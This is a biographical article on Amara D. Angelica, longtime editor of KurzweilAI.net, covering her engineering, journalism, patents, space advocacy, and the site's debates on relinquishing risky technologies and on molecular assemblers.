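# Amara D. Angelica: technology journalist and editor of KurzweilAI.net

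## Engineering, journalism and space advocacy

Amara D. Angelica is an American technology journalist best known as editor of KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. She also edited and researched books for Kurzweil and worked on a film of his. Outside his organisation, she worked as an aerospace engineer, wrote for computer and broadcasting magazines, was a director at a company that developed patents, and campaigned for human settlement in space.

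Kurzweil became known for machines that read and speak. In *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), his own company, Kurzweil AI Network, credited him as the principal developer of the first optical character recognition system that could handle any typeface, the first machine to read print aloud to blind people and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. He received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999. By then he was also writing books about the future of artificial intelligence, and he has continued to write them. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* introduces him as the author of *The Singularity Is Nearer* and a developer of artificial intelligence for 61 years.

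The Singularity of that title is Kurzweil's central idea, a future period of technological change so fast and deep that he called it "a rupture in the fabric of human history" when the website opened on February 22, 2001. He expects it because he thinks technology grows exponentially, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

Most of the public information about Angelica's other work comes from two short biographies. The National Space Society's *Amara Angelica Biography* is undated but lists a book from 2008. *Amara Angelica*, from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, must be older, because it describes the same book as forthcoming. Angelica probably provided the details for both, so they are decent evidence of which jobs she held but much weaker evidence of how large her part in each was.

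### Grumman Aerospace

Angelica's background is in aerospace engineering. According to the National Space Society, her work at Grumman Aerospace included human factors engineering on the Lunar Module, the craft in which Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon. Human factors engineers fit machines to the people who will operate them. On a spacecraft, they help decide where the displays and controls go, what a crew member in a pressure suit can see and reach, and how many things the crew must attend to at once.

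At Grumman she also did mission and operations analysis for military electronic warfare and electronic intelligence systems. Electronic warfare systems jam or deceive an enemy's radar and radio. Electronic intelligence systems collect signals, chiefly from radar, to show where the transmitters are and what they can do. An analyst's job is to work out how a crew would use the equipment on a mission, against which defences, and how well it would perform. It does not usually include designing the circuits. The society gives no dates for either post and does not say which parts of the Lunar Module she worked on.

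### Journalism, publicity and broadcasting

The same biography lists the periodicals she wrote for, which had very different readers. *InfoWorld* and *Computerworld* were computer industry trade papers, and *TechWeek* also covered the technology business. *Broadcast Management/Engineering* was for people who ran and equipped radio and television stations. *The Futurist* was the magazine of the World Future Society, an association for people who study or speculate about the future. *CoEvolution Quarterly* grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the counterculture's guide to tools and ideas, and in the 1970s it devoted many pages to a debate about colonies in orbit.

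It is unclear whether Angelica took part in that debate, since the society names no individual articles and gives no years. But *CoEvolution Quarterly*, one of the titles it lists, became *Whole Earth Review* in 1985, so she was writing for magazines by then at the latest, well before KurzweilAI.net existed.

Angelica also worked in public relations and advertising for technology, according to the National Space Society, and in particular wrote white papers, which companies use to explain a technology to possible customers or investors. The society also describes her as a radio producer, engineer and host, a video scriptwriter and producer, a composer and player of synthesizer music, a webmaster and a web programmer. It names no employer, station or programme for these roles, so it is hard to tell which were jobs and which were sidelines. Her work as a webmaster and web programmer is the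 closest to what she later did for Kurzweil.

### Technology Innovations and the patents

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Angelica was also, "until recently", Director of Innovations at Technology Innovations LLC. She worked there as a science writer and editor and developed intellectual property in biomedicine, biophysics, nanoelectronics and bionanotechnology. The National Space Society's biography does not mention this post.

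Michael Weiner, a former Xerox sales manager, founded Technology Innovations in February 1999 to develop intellectual property, according to a profile of him in The Wall Street Transcript (2005). The company's main product was patents. In August 2000 it set up a subsidiary, Biomed Solutions, to invest in biomedical and nanotechnology ideas at their earliest stage and turn them into licences or new companies. One of those companies was Biophan, which worked on making pacemakers and similar implants safe inside MRI scanners. Kurzweil sat on Biophan's scientific advisory board, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael L. Weiner*, so Angelica's two employers knew each other. Which of them she met first is not on record.

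Angelica's posts at KurzweilAI.net and Technology Innovations probably overlapped. The Lifeboat biography describes her as the current editor of KurzweilAI.net and "also" a director at Technology Innovations until recently. It mentions a forthcoming book, so it was written before 2008. Patent filings also suggest an overlap, since she was inventing with Weiner by 2005.

*Amara D. Angelica*, a page in the online patent database Trea, lists two granted patents and six published applications under her name. The patent office normally publishes an application before deciding whether to grant a patent. Several of the eight entries are repeat filings, and together they cover three inventions.

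| Invention | Applications published | Patents granted | Company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that treats organisms with energy | September 2005, November 2008, July 2012 | None listed | Biomed Solutions (2008 and 2012) |
| Clay microtubules that release substances in order | December 2007 | None listed | None |
| Heart monitor that attaches to clothing | November 2008, January 2014 | October 2013, March 2016 | Kurzweil Wearable Computing, then Medicomp |

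The energy device has the clearest tie to her employer. *Process and apparatus for treating biological organisms* (Weiner, Angelica and colleagues, 2005) proposed an apparatus that emits energy and delivers it to a living thing. One of its six inventors, Jack Tuszynski of the University of Alberta, also helped Weiner start OncoVista, a company with a blood test for spreading tumours. A later application with the same title lists the same six inventors in a different order (MacDonald, Angelica and colleagues, 2008), and by then Biomed Solutions owned the rights.

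In *Halloysite Microtubule Processes, Structures, and Compositions*, Cooper and Angelica (2007), the only two inventors, started from halloysite, a clay whose crystals form hollow tubes. A typical tube is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long and about 70 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, with a bore of about 40 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes have a similar shape, but manufacturers have to synthesise them, usually a few grams at a time, whereas halloysite is mined in Utah and New Zealand.

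Earlier inventors had already patented ways of loading such tubes with a drug or a pesticide that then leaks out slowly. Cooper and Angelica wanted two or more substances to come out in a set order, and their method goes like this:

1. Fill the tube with the substance that is to come out last.
2. Wash that substance out of the stretches nearer the two ends, so that it remains only in the middle.
3. Fill the stretches on either side of the middle with the second substance. It lies closer to the openings, so it escapes first.

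A third substance can fill the outermost parts of the tubes and come out before the other two. The intended use was a hair-removing cosmetic whose tubes could hold a depilatory, a moisturiser and a local anaesthetic.

The application, which they filed on July 18, 2005, names no company, but there is a fair case that it came out of Angelica's job. Trea's *Technology Innovations, LLC* lists the firm's trademark filings, including NanoClay, NaturalNano and Nanotubule in February 2004, Hallotubes that November, and Halloytubes on June 10, 2005, five weeks before Cooper and Angelica filed. The firm was registering names for halloysite tubes that summer, so it had an obvious interest in what could be put inside them.

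Neither invention appears to have led to a granted patent. Patent Leaderboard's *Technology Innovations*, which uses US patent office data to the end of 2025, lists 26 patents granted to the company and 26 inventors, and Angelica is not among them. That list would not include a patent granted to Biomed Solutions, but Trea lists none of those under her name either.

The invention that did succeed came through her association with Kurzweil. On May 16, 2007, he, Angelica and three others applied for a patent on a heart monitor that fastens to ordinary clothing, usually a bra. *Garment accessory with electrocardiogram sensors* (Kurzweil, Albrecht and colleagues, 2008) describes the drawbacks of the usual equipment. Some heart disorders come and go, often without symptoms, so a doctor may need a recording that runs for days or weeks. To make one, a technician shaves and abrades the patient's skin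 and glues on electrodes. These have trailing wires and hurt when they come off, and the gel under them can irritate the skin.

Their alternative was a thin flexible band that slips under the lower edge of the bra. The bra's tension holds at least two sensors of conductive rubber or silicone against the skin without glue. A small battery-powered module amplifies the signal and sends it by radio to a phone or handheld computer, which can forward it to a monitoring centre for a physician to read. A chest strap or climbing harness could replace the bra.

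The patent office took more than six years to grant the patent, and the result was narrower than the five had requested. Their first claim, in 2008, covered any such strip shorter than the distance around the wearer, with fasteners at its ends and two sensors. The patent issued on October 15, 2013 (Kurzweil, Albrecht and colleagues, 2013) covered only a strip about half the length of the chest's circumference, with the sensors at the fasteners and stiff tabs that fold away from the skin. By then, ownership had passed from Kurzweil Wearable Computing to Medicomp, a Florida company. A second patent on the same accessory followed in March 2016.

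Under American law, only people who helped conceive what a patent claims can be named as inventors, so Angelica's listing on these documents means that she did more than write them up. A patent does not divide credit among its inventors, so it is unclear how much of each idea was hers. She was already editing Kurzweil's website when he filed for the heart monitor patent, which shows that her work with him went beyond writing and editing.

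### Space advocacy

Angelica remained interested in space after leaving Grumman. According to the National Space Society, she has strongly supported space settlement since the early 1970s. She worked for the cause with Barbara Marx Hubbard, a futurist on the society's board of governors, Stan Rosen, one of its directors, and the World Future Society, whose magazine she wrote for. If the date is right, her support predates the L5 Society, the best-known group of the 1970s to campaign for colonies in orbit, which began in 1975.

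The L5 Society merged with the National Space Institute in 1987 to form the National Space Society, whose stated mission is "to advance the human settlement of space". Angelica later sat on its board of directors. The society's *Former NSS Directors and Officers* lists her as a director, along with more than 200 others, including the astronaut Buzz Aldrin and the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler. The list covers everyone who has held either position since the merger but gives no dates, so she could have served at any time between 1987 and the writing of her biography, which calls her a former board member.

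She also belonged to the Space Development Steering Committee. Howard Bloom, an author who had run a large public relations firm for the record industry, founded it in 2006 as a coalition of former astronauts, space experts and leaders of groups such as the National Space Society and the Mars Society. Its purpose was publicity, and in a statement carried by the Alliance for Space Development, the committee called the space community's plans for permanent homes beyond Earth "private visions" and promised to make them public. Angelica worked closely on strategy and promotion with Bloom and with Mark Hopkins, a senior officer of the National Space Society. Her years in public relations would have suited her to that work.

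It is unclear how much of an organisation the committee was. NASA Watch's *Arm Waving Space Advocates* (August 2018) complained of strange e-mails from it, full of "wacky conspiratorial arm waving language", and put the word "group" in quotation marks because the committee boasted of its membership but would not identify all of its members when asked. Angelica's biography does not say when she joined Bloom's committee or whether she was still a member at the time of the complaint.

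## Editing KurzweilAI.net

By one account, Angelica edited KurzweilAI.net for 18 years, which is most of the site's life. She may have been there from the beginning, but the press release for the site's launch does not mention her.

### The launch in 2001

Kurzweil unveiled the site at TED11, a technology conference in Monterey, California. According to the release from Kurzweil AI Network, the site was for "the educated lay public", who could go there to read what leading thinkers expected of the future.

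Visitors typed questions to Ramona, an animated woman who answered aloud, with moving lips and a suitable expression. She could explain hundreds of topics, which the site called "thoughts", and talk about her career as a virtual rock star. "The Brain", a map of linked ideas, appeared alongside her answers, so someone who asked about nanotechnology could see connected topics and move on to them. Kurzweil called Ramona his female alter ego, and he performed as her at the conference while software turned him into a singing Ramona in real time.

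He predicted that within several years people would be talking to such characters on websites and over the phone to get information or buy things. He was broadly right but expected it too soon, since Apple's Siri did not arrive until 2011. Ramona had a mixed reception. In *Stand-Ins*, a mailing-list post written two days after the launch, Butler (2001) noted that the animation ran only in Internet Explorer and found her "a bit too fidgety".

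Word of the site had spread through people who already followed nanotechnology. Hall announced it to readers of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in a piece titled *KurzweilAI.Net*, mostly in the words of the press release. The site's main text was a summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, the book Kurzweil was then writing.

### The debate with Bill Joy

The site also took up an argument that began in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that some research was too dangerous to continue. He worried that the microbes and machines produced by genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might be able to copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought a small group might one day make a self-copying weapon with little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons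 require rare materials and large facilities. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers would give up the most dangerous lines of work, much as the United States had given up biological weapons.

Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies, though he did not want to stop the research. He was replying to Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, who also opposed relinquishing the research, but because he doubted that the danger was real. Dertouzos had argued that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone copy themselves. Kurzweil called this shortsighted, because he thought that such machines were coming and would be dangerous.

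In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these technologies were inevitable because they would come from many small advances in many fields, not from one project that a government could close. He said a ban broad enough to work would take a totalitarian state to enforce and would drive the research underground, to the people least likely to be careful.

He also thought the benefits were too great to lose. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, MIT Technology Review's edition of the same reply, he wrote that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is a weak argument against Joy, who wanted to give up only certain lines of research.

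Kurzweil accepted relinquishment in a narrow form, supporting guidelines under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. Otherwise he relied on ethical rules, oversight and defences. His main evidence was that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses tolerable, even though viruses also copy themselves and people keep writing new ones.

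One objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil answered that this is why so many people are willing to release them and why defenders do not try harder. His point about motives is reasonable, but it does not help much if the first serious attack does irreversible damage. Kurzweil expected defences to keep up with the threat, while Joy thought no one should count on that.

The two men also argued in person about whether people should embrace such technologies or try to stop them, in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), recorded on December 7.

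### Editor and editor-in-chief

The launch release lists Kurzweil as both chief executive and editor-in-chief of the site. It does not mention Angelica, but this is weak evidence that she had not yet joined, because it lists no other staff either. The earliest dated evidence of her in the job is an April 2003 article about a congressional hearing on nanotechnology, which gives her title as Editor. She could have started at any time in the site's first two years, and no source explains how she came to join.

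Kurzweil, as editor-in-chief, held the senior title. If he and Angelica divided the work in the usual way, he set the site's direction and had the final say, while she ran the site and did most of the daily selecting, cutting and checking. Neither seems to have described the arrangement in public, though, and no source credits her with choosing any of the essays discussed here. She was probably also working for Technology Innovations during some of these years, so the site may not have been a full-time job at first.

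### Essays, news and the newsletter

Many of the site's essays had already appeared elsewhere and were republished in a set format. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril*, for example, was published in *Interactive Week* on October 23, 2000, and on KurzweilAI.net on April 9, 2001. Above the text is a two-sentence summary of Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply. A note below that gives both dates and the name of the original publication.

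That example predates the first evidence of Angelica as editor, but the site continued to republish articles afterward. In June 2003 it republished James John Bell's introduction to the singularity, "Exploring the 'Singularity'", from *The Futurist*, a magazine Angelica had written for.

Kurzweil himself wrote much of the material. *The Ray Kurzweil Reader* (Kurzweil, 2003) collected 30 of his essays from the site in a PDF that July. The site was then less than two and a half years old, so it had been publishing him about once a month. The essays ranged from one on how to build a brain to a review of the film *The Matrix Reloaded*.

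News items were much shorter. Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) consists of a headline, the date, the source (*CIO* magazine) and two paragraphs of quotation from Kurzweil, again on relinquishment. He says that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped" and that developing legal standards and defences is a race.

According to the National Space Society, Angelica edited both the site and its e-mail newsletter, Accelerating Intelligence, which carried this material. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the newsletter as daily, while KurzweilAI advertised it as "daily or weekly". It contained brief reports of breakthroughs in science and technology and notices of new essays, blog posts, events, videos and books.

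Producing the daily newsletter meant going through a large amount of science news, picking out a few items and summarizing each accurately in a few lines. Angelica's years in the computer trade press would have been good practice for this. The newsletter constantly needed new material, which probably also helped turn the site from a collection of essays into a news service. She wrote for the site as well, and was still doing so in 2011, when it published her article on Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

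### Drexler and Smalley

The best-documented exchange from her time as editor was about molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Assemblers would make molecular manufacturing possible, and ones that could copy themselves would be the machines Joy feared. K. Eric Drexler, who had made the idea famous in the 1980s, thought they could work, but Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, disagreed.

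Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce of anything, so assemblers would be useless unless they copied themselves. But he did not think even one was possible. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction, and its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. It would need "magic fingers", a phrase quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

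In April 2003 Drexler replied in an open letter that assemblers would not have fingers of that kind. Enzymes have no such fingers either, yet they assemble molecules very precisely. Smalley promised an answer within a few weeks. After more than two months without one, Drexler wrote again, and KurzweilAI.net published the second letter on July 17. In *Toward closure*, Drexler (2003) reminded Smalley that in 1999 Smalley himself had expected people to learn to build things "one atom at a time".

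That December, *Chemical & Engineering News* published both men's arguments together, introduced by Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003). Smalley used the comparison with enzymes against Drexler. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon, so a machine that worked like an enzyme could not make most of what modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his machines would not use enzymes or water. They would bring reactive molecules together mechanically and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley did not accept that pushing two molecules together was enough to make them react as intended, and only laboratory work could have settled this central disagreement.

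Kurzweil sided with Drexler the same day. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) argued that Smalley was denying "both the promise and the peril" of the technology and that this would leave researchers without useful guidance. He had made much the same complaint about Dertouzos. He also predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s, but nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by late 2026.

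### A party to the debate

Kurzweil owned the site, was its editor-in-chief and took a side in its main debates, so it is fair to doubt that it could host them evenly. These two debates mostly support that doubt. In its first seven weeks the site republished at least three essays against relinquishment, two by Kurzweil and a third, harsher than either, by the philosopher Max More. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More (2000) accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies. A note above the essay directed readers to Kurzweil's response to Joy, which also attacked Joy's proposal.

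The assembler debate was similar. The site carried Drexler's letter and Kurzweil's commentary, both of which opposed Smalley. *Chemical & Engineering News* was fairer, since it alternated between Drexler and Smalley and gave Smalley, the sceptic, the final turn.

The site did give space to other critics. The list of essays at the Kurzweil Library includes a debate on machine consciousness between Kurzweil and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who doubts that software can be conscious. It also includes Kurzweil's response to "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly had pointed out that an exponential curve seems about to shoot upwards from any point on it, so the Singularity would always look close.

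These were serious objections, and a regular reader of the site would have come across them, each with a reply from Kurzweil. The site was at least open about whose opinions it was publishing. For example, the summary above the commentary on Smalley attributes its verdict to Kurzweil by name. KurzweilAI.net is best thought of as a magazine with a point of view, useful to anyone who knew what that view was. It is hard to say how much of this Angelica decided, since Kurzweil outranked her.

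### The Kurzweil Library and Mindplex

By June 2019 the site was called Kurzweil Network and its mix of material had changed. It carried news items about a robot bee, a robot hummingbird and the first photographs of a black hole, background pieces on subjects such as MRI scanners, and at least three other pages promoting Kurzweil's novel *Danielle*. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes Kurzweil Network as "a small format digest" and the home of Kurzweil's collected writing.

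KurzweilAI.net has since become the Kurzweil Library. Its *about + contact* (2025) lists Kurzweil as publisher, Sarah Black as library editor, and three other people who handle communications and the website, but not Angelica. The Library still selects science and technology stories, but much of it is an archive of Kurzweil's books, essays, inventions and press appearances.

The collection also covers the argument over relinquishment. One of Kurzweil's letters there is about delaying the development of large language models. He had declined to sign the 2023 call for a pause, partly because those who paused would fall behind those who did not. He had made a similar argument to Joy more than 20 years earlier.

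Angelica seems to have left without an announcement. The figure of 18 years comes from Mindplex, the magazine where she worked next. If she started between the site's launch in February 2001 and April 2003, 18 years would have ended between February 2019 and April 2021. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019), published in March 2019, lists her affiliation as Kurzweil Technologies, the site's parent company, which is consistent with that range. The figure may be rounded, and it probably came from Angelica herself, so the true date could fall a little outside the range. Her departure may have been related to the site's change of format, but no source connects the two.

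An undated Mindplex page introduces Angelica as senior editor and co-founder. It mentions a June 2022 concert, so it is no older than that. Mindplex is a magazine and social media platform about the Singularity. It grew out of SingularityNET, an artificial intelligence project led by researcher Ben Goertzel, and planned to reward good contributions with reputation scores and digital tokens. Goertzel was its editor-in-chief, so Angelica was again editing a publication about the Singularity under one of the idea's best-known advocates.

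## What she wrote under her own name

Three signed pieces give a fair idea of Angelica as a writer: a news report from 2003, an essay in a 2008 book and an interview from 2011. The report and the interview mainly present other people's views. The essay has more of her own, though it also relies heavily on other people's ideas.

### The nanotechnology hearing

On April 9, 2003, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research and to study its effects on society. Angelica reported on it for KurzweilAI.net that month. One of the four witnesses was Kurzweil, who owned the site she edited.

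The other three were Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University studying nanotechnology's environmental effects; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny robots that hunt and multiply, had come out a few months earlier, and self-copying machines were discussed throughout the morning.

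The House Committee on Science's official transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), shows that the witnesses disagreed widely about such machines. Kurzweil thought, as Smalley had, that manufacturers would need some kind of self-replication. He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in length every decade, so he expected the golden age of nanotechnology in the 2020s. As one safeguard, he discussed building machines that must obtain a code before they can copy themselves and do not pass it on to their copies. But he admitted that a determined opponent could redesign the machines to retain the code, so defences would have to keep improving.

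Peterson also expected molecular manufacturing to arrive, and thought deliberate abuse was the worst danger. She said she had spent more than 20 years looking for a substantive technical argument against it without finding one, and she asked Congress to have unbiased physicists review whether it was feasible. Colvin, a chemist, doubted that it was. She found many of the proposed self-replicating designs untenable, and she thought nanobots were distracting people from particles already in products, such as the nanoscale ceramics in sunscreens, which nobody knew whether to worry about.

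David Wu, a congressman from Oregon, asked the best question of the day when he asked why a small self-copying machine should be possible if nobody can build a large one. Kurzweil pointed to living cells. Peterson said that very small parts can be perfect, since each atom is either in the right place or not, while the parts of a large machine always have flaws. Colvin later objected that a self-copying machine also needs a power source and several working systems, which won't fit at that scale. Peterson's answer doesn't address this objection. Cells do fit everything in, but even a bacterium is usually about a thousand nanometres long, far bigger than the structures Colvin had in mind.

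Winner said he knew too little to judge which forecasts were likely. He worried about irreversible harm and rejected Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, because a virus stays inside computer systems while nanotechnology's products would enter people's bodies and the environment. Kurzweil replied that nobody was proposing to release self-replicating machines into nature. That is a fair answer about the industry's intentions, but it does not address deliberate misuse, which Kurzweil himself considered the more serious threat.

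Kurzweil thought existing regulations were nearly sufficient for nanoparticles. He worried more that regulation would slow people developing defences, since a bioterrorist does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. He favoured a few narrow restrictions, such as not funding work on making common cold and flu viruses more destructive. Colvin wanted to study the new materials before regulating them. Peterson expected voluntary safety rules to gradually become requirements, as she said had happened in biotechnology. Winner wanted small, contained trials, and asked why nanotechnology deserved so much public money when schools were short of it.

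Colvin made the most concrete proposal, to spend five percent of nanotechnology research funds on societal, ethical and environmental studies. She guessed the share was then below one percent. Her model was the Human Genome Project, which had set aside three to five percent for such work. Kurzweil supported a similar range.

Winner mainly proposed that panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as juries are, hear experts and advise on policy. When Dana Rohrabacher, a congressman from California, objected that panels would give "nuts" a platform, Kurzweil defended the panels, saying that they and a lot of public discussion might be better than the breakdown over genetically modified food in Europe. Peterson wanted public outreach perhaps even more than academic research. Colvin said scientists should supply the data and leave the public and policy makers to weigh the risks and benefits.

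Angelica's report has several mistakes. It credits Colvin's five percent proposal to "Cole", but nobody of that name testified or sat on the committee. It also attributes to "Cole" a call for broad public discussion that is closest to something Peterson said, and it attributes Congressman Brad Sherman's remark about lunch to the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert. Angelica could not have checked the quotations against the official transcript, which did not appear until late that summer, but a witness list would have given her Colvin's name. The error about the lunch remark is minor, but misnaming Colvin matters because a reader who wanted to follow up her proposal would have looked for the wrong person.

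The report also says that Kurzweil summed up a consensus. He did claim "a real consensus on this committee" in reply to Gil Gutknecht, a congressman from Minnesota, and he was partly right. All four witnesses wanted more public discussion and supported studying the technology's effects. But Kurzweil wanted discussion to avoid the "irrational and emotional reactions" that had held back genetically modified crops. Winner, who spoke next, said that treating people who refuse a technology as irrational would be "extremely destructive", and he thought the public might have good reasons to refuse.

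They disagreed even more about where the research should lead. Sherman asked each witness how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Peterson 25 to 30 and Colvin 45, while Winner said, "Actually, I hope never."

Winner's later account suggests that he had not joined a consensus. In an abridged version of his testimony, published by the newsletter NetFuture (2003), he criticised promoters for calling a technology inevitable, because this tells the public that it has no part in the decision. At the hearing, Peterson had called the technology's progress "inexorable", and Kurzweil had said there was no choice but to guide it. Winner also described attempts to create "posthumans" as "ghoulish research".

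In a note of May 9, which NetFuture also printed, he wrote that "much to everybody's surprise" his panels had gone into the bill that the House had just passed. They remained in the final law, which President George W. Bush signed that December. Kurzweil did make the claim that Angelica reported, but she gave him, her employer, the last word on a question where another witness had openly disagreed with him. There is no evidence that she did so deliberately.

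### Watson and DeepQA

In January 2011 Angelica interviewed Eric Brown, a research manager at IBM, about Watson. The following month Watson beat two of the most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Players lose money for wrong answers, so Watson had to find an answer and estimate how likely it was to be right.

The software behind it was DeepQA, which the interview describes as an "open, pluggable architecture of analytics". In plainer terms, it was a framework into which engineers could slot many small programs, each with its own way of analysing a question or a piece of evidence. It worked in five steps:

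1. Analyse the clue to find out what kind of answer it wants, such as a person, a city or a chess move.
2. Search a large store of text and databases, and list everything that might be the answer, often hundreds of candidates.
3. Look for further evidence about each candidate, for instance by searching again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue.
4. Run dozens of scoring programs on that evidence.
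5. Combine the scores into one level of confidence for each candidate, and press the buzzer only if the best one is high enough.

In the fourth step, DeepQA used different programs to score possible answers. IBM's researchers gave the example of a clue about who "was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which the system found a passage saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts matching words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score because both names are in the passage, but one that compares the grammar can identify Nixon as the person pardoned. DeepQA learned how much weight to give each program by practising on old clues with known answers.

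On February 13, the day before the first match aired, Angelica posted a link to the interview on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. Kelly Anderson, a member of the list, had been asking about Watson after seeing a television documentary. Angelica wrote that she had interviewed Brown because she had "similar questions", and she asked for critiques or questions for a follow-up.

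*Watson on NOVA* (Anderson, 2011) replied within a day. Anderson liked the article, especially the part about how IBM might make money from the technology, and sent about a dozen questions. They included whether "open" meant open source or only open to customers, how IBM indexed the text before the game, and whether the system learned to understand questions, to find answers, or both. These are basic points, so the interview seems to have explained the system's overall design better than how its parts worked. There is no sign that Angelica did the follow-up.

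Anderson's most important question was how much effort it would take to adapt the system to medical diagnosis. It was clear from the interview that IBM had to build and tune DeepQA for *Jeopardy!*, which had taken four years according to the documentary. Adapting it to medicine turned out to take a great deal of effort, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022 after years of disappointing results. Large language models, which can answer questions on almost any subject without being rebuilt for each one, have since replaced systems like DeepQA.

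### "Communicating with the Universe"

Angelica wrote an essay for *Year Million*, a collection edited by the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick, in which scientists and novelists imagine life a million years from now. KurzweilAI.net published an updated version of the essay in July 2010. The essay is the only piece of her writing that the National Space Society names in its biography of her.

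In *Communicating with the universe*, Angelica (2010) predicts that a descendant of the internet will spread through the galaxy and beyond, joining other civilisations in a "Universenet". It would begin with the Interplanetary Internet, a network that NASA was planning for spacecraft and eventually for the Moon and Mars. The rest of the essay is about how to extend such a network to the stars, and the first obstacle is energy. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico used a megawatt of power, enough for about a thousand homes, to send a 210-byte message, concentrated in a narrow beam, towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Reaching more distant stars and other galaxies would take far more power, perhaps as much as the Sun produces.

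She thinks civilisation will get there by growing. Citing the physicist Martin Hoffert and others, she writes that if energy use rises by two percent a year, people will need all the sunlight that reaches Earth within 400 years, and the Sun's entire output within 1,000. The first figure is about right, but the second is too low. Starting from about 15 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2004, growth at that rate would take nearly 1,600 years to match the Sun's output. The error makes little difference to a forecast about the next million years, but it suggests that she didn't check the number.

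Distance is a harder problem, because a message to even the nearest star system could not get a reply in less than eight years. Angelica suggests getting around this with wormholes or with quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two separated particles give linked results. This is the weakest part of the essay. She writes that the physicist John Cramer had presented evidence of a message sent 50 microseconds into the past. But each particle's results look random on their own, so nobody can read a message in them without also receiving an ordinary signal, which travels no faster than light. Cramer later concluded that his scheme could not work.

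The sections on slower methods are better. Christopher Rose, an electrical engineer at Rutgers University, had shown that sending a long message over a great distance is more efficient with an inscribed object than with a radio signal. If other civilisations have worked this out, their messages may already be sitting on asteroids or orbiting nearby planets. Angelica also reports the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's argument that searches for alien signals might fail because astronomers look for regular patterns and would discard an efficiently coded signal, which looks like random noise.

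She then turns to transmitting people. Martine Rothblatt, a satellite entrepreneur, had proposed sending "bemes", or units of an individual's personality, such as memories, mannerisms and beliefs. In March 2007 Rothblatt's project began beaming recordings of this kind into space, each with a consent form allowing whoever received it to bring the person back. Angelica later considers black holes as computers and archives, an idea based on work by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd.

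Nearly all of these proposals come from other people, and Angelica rarely argues with them. One exception is her suggestion that quasars, the brilliant cores of distant galaxies, might be "galactic Web sites", which she immediately calls unlikely because most of them formed too early in the universe's history. She shows her attitude mostly through optimism and jokes, as when she wonders whether black holes from two colliding galaxies will have incompatible operating systems.

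The essay is also the best evidence of what she thought about artificial intelligence. She writes about uploaded minds and "hyperintelligent operators" as things to expect, and the dangers she discusses are mostly exploding stars, asteroids and weapons. She mentions a computer trying to take over the world only when summarizing a 1962 novel, *A for Andromeda*. This suggests that the risks of AI were not her main concern in 2008, though she does not say so directly. Her later views on them are unclear.

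The site where she worked announced the book that August. The notice, The Kurzweil Library's *Year Million* (2008), is a few sentences long and includes a "full disclosure" that the site's editor had written a chapter.

Alvaro Zinos-Amaro, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, thought the essay went over familiar ideas with "enough of a fresh slant to recommend it". He was too generous in finding her case for faster-than-light signals plausible. He was more sceptical about bemes, and asked whether a machine working from them would recreate a person or only an imperfect approximation. Angelica reports, without comment, Rothblatt's answer that the receivers could fill the gaps using television and internet broadcasts from Earth. The broadcasts might help them recreate the person's surroundings, but could not supply private memories that nobody had recorded.

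Other reviewers discussed the book but not her chapter. Publishers Weekly's *Year Million* found the contributors' ideas "truly funky", though it thought they sometimes sounded like "a bunch of dudes". SFScope's *A review of Year Million edited by Damien Broderick* (2009), written for the magazine *Analog*, complained that the book eventually becomes a list of possible wonders and stops explaining how anyone would achieve them. That is also a reasonable criticism of Angelica's essay, which starts with a network NASA was planning and ends with black-hole computers, with very little about the steps in between.

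## Editing and research for Kurzweil's books and film

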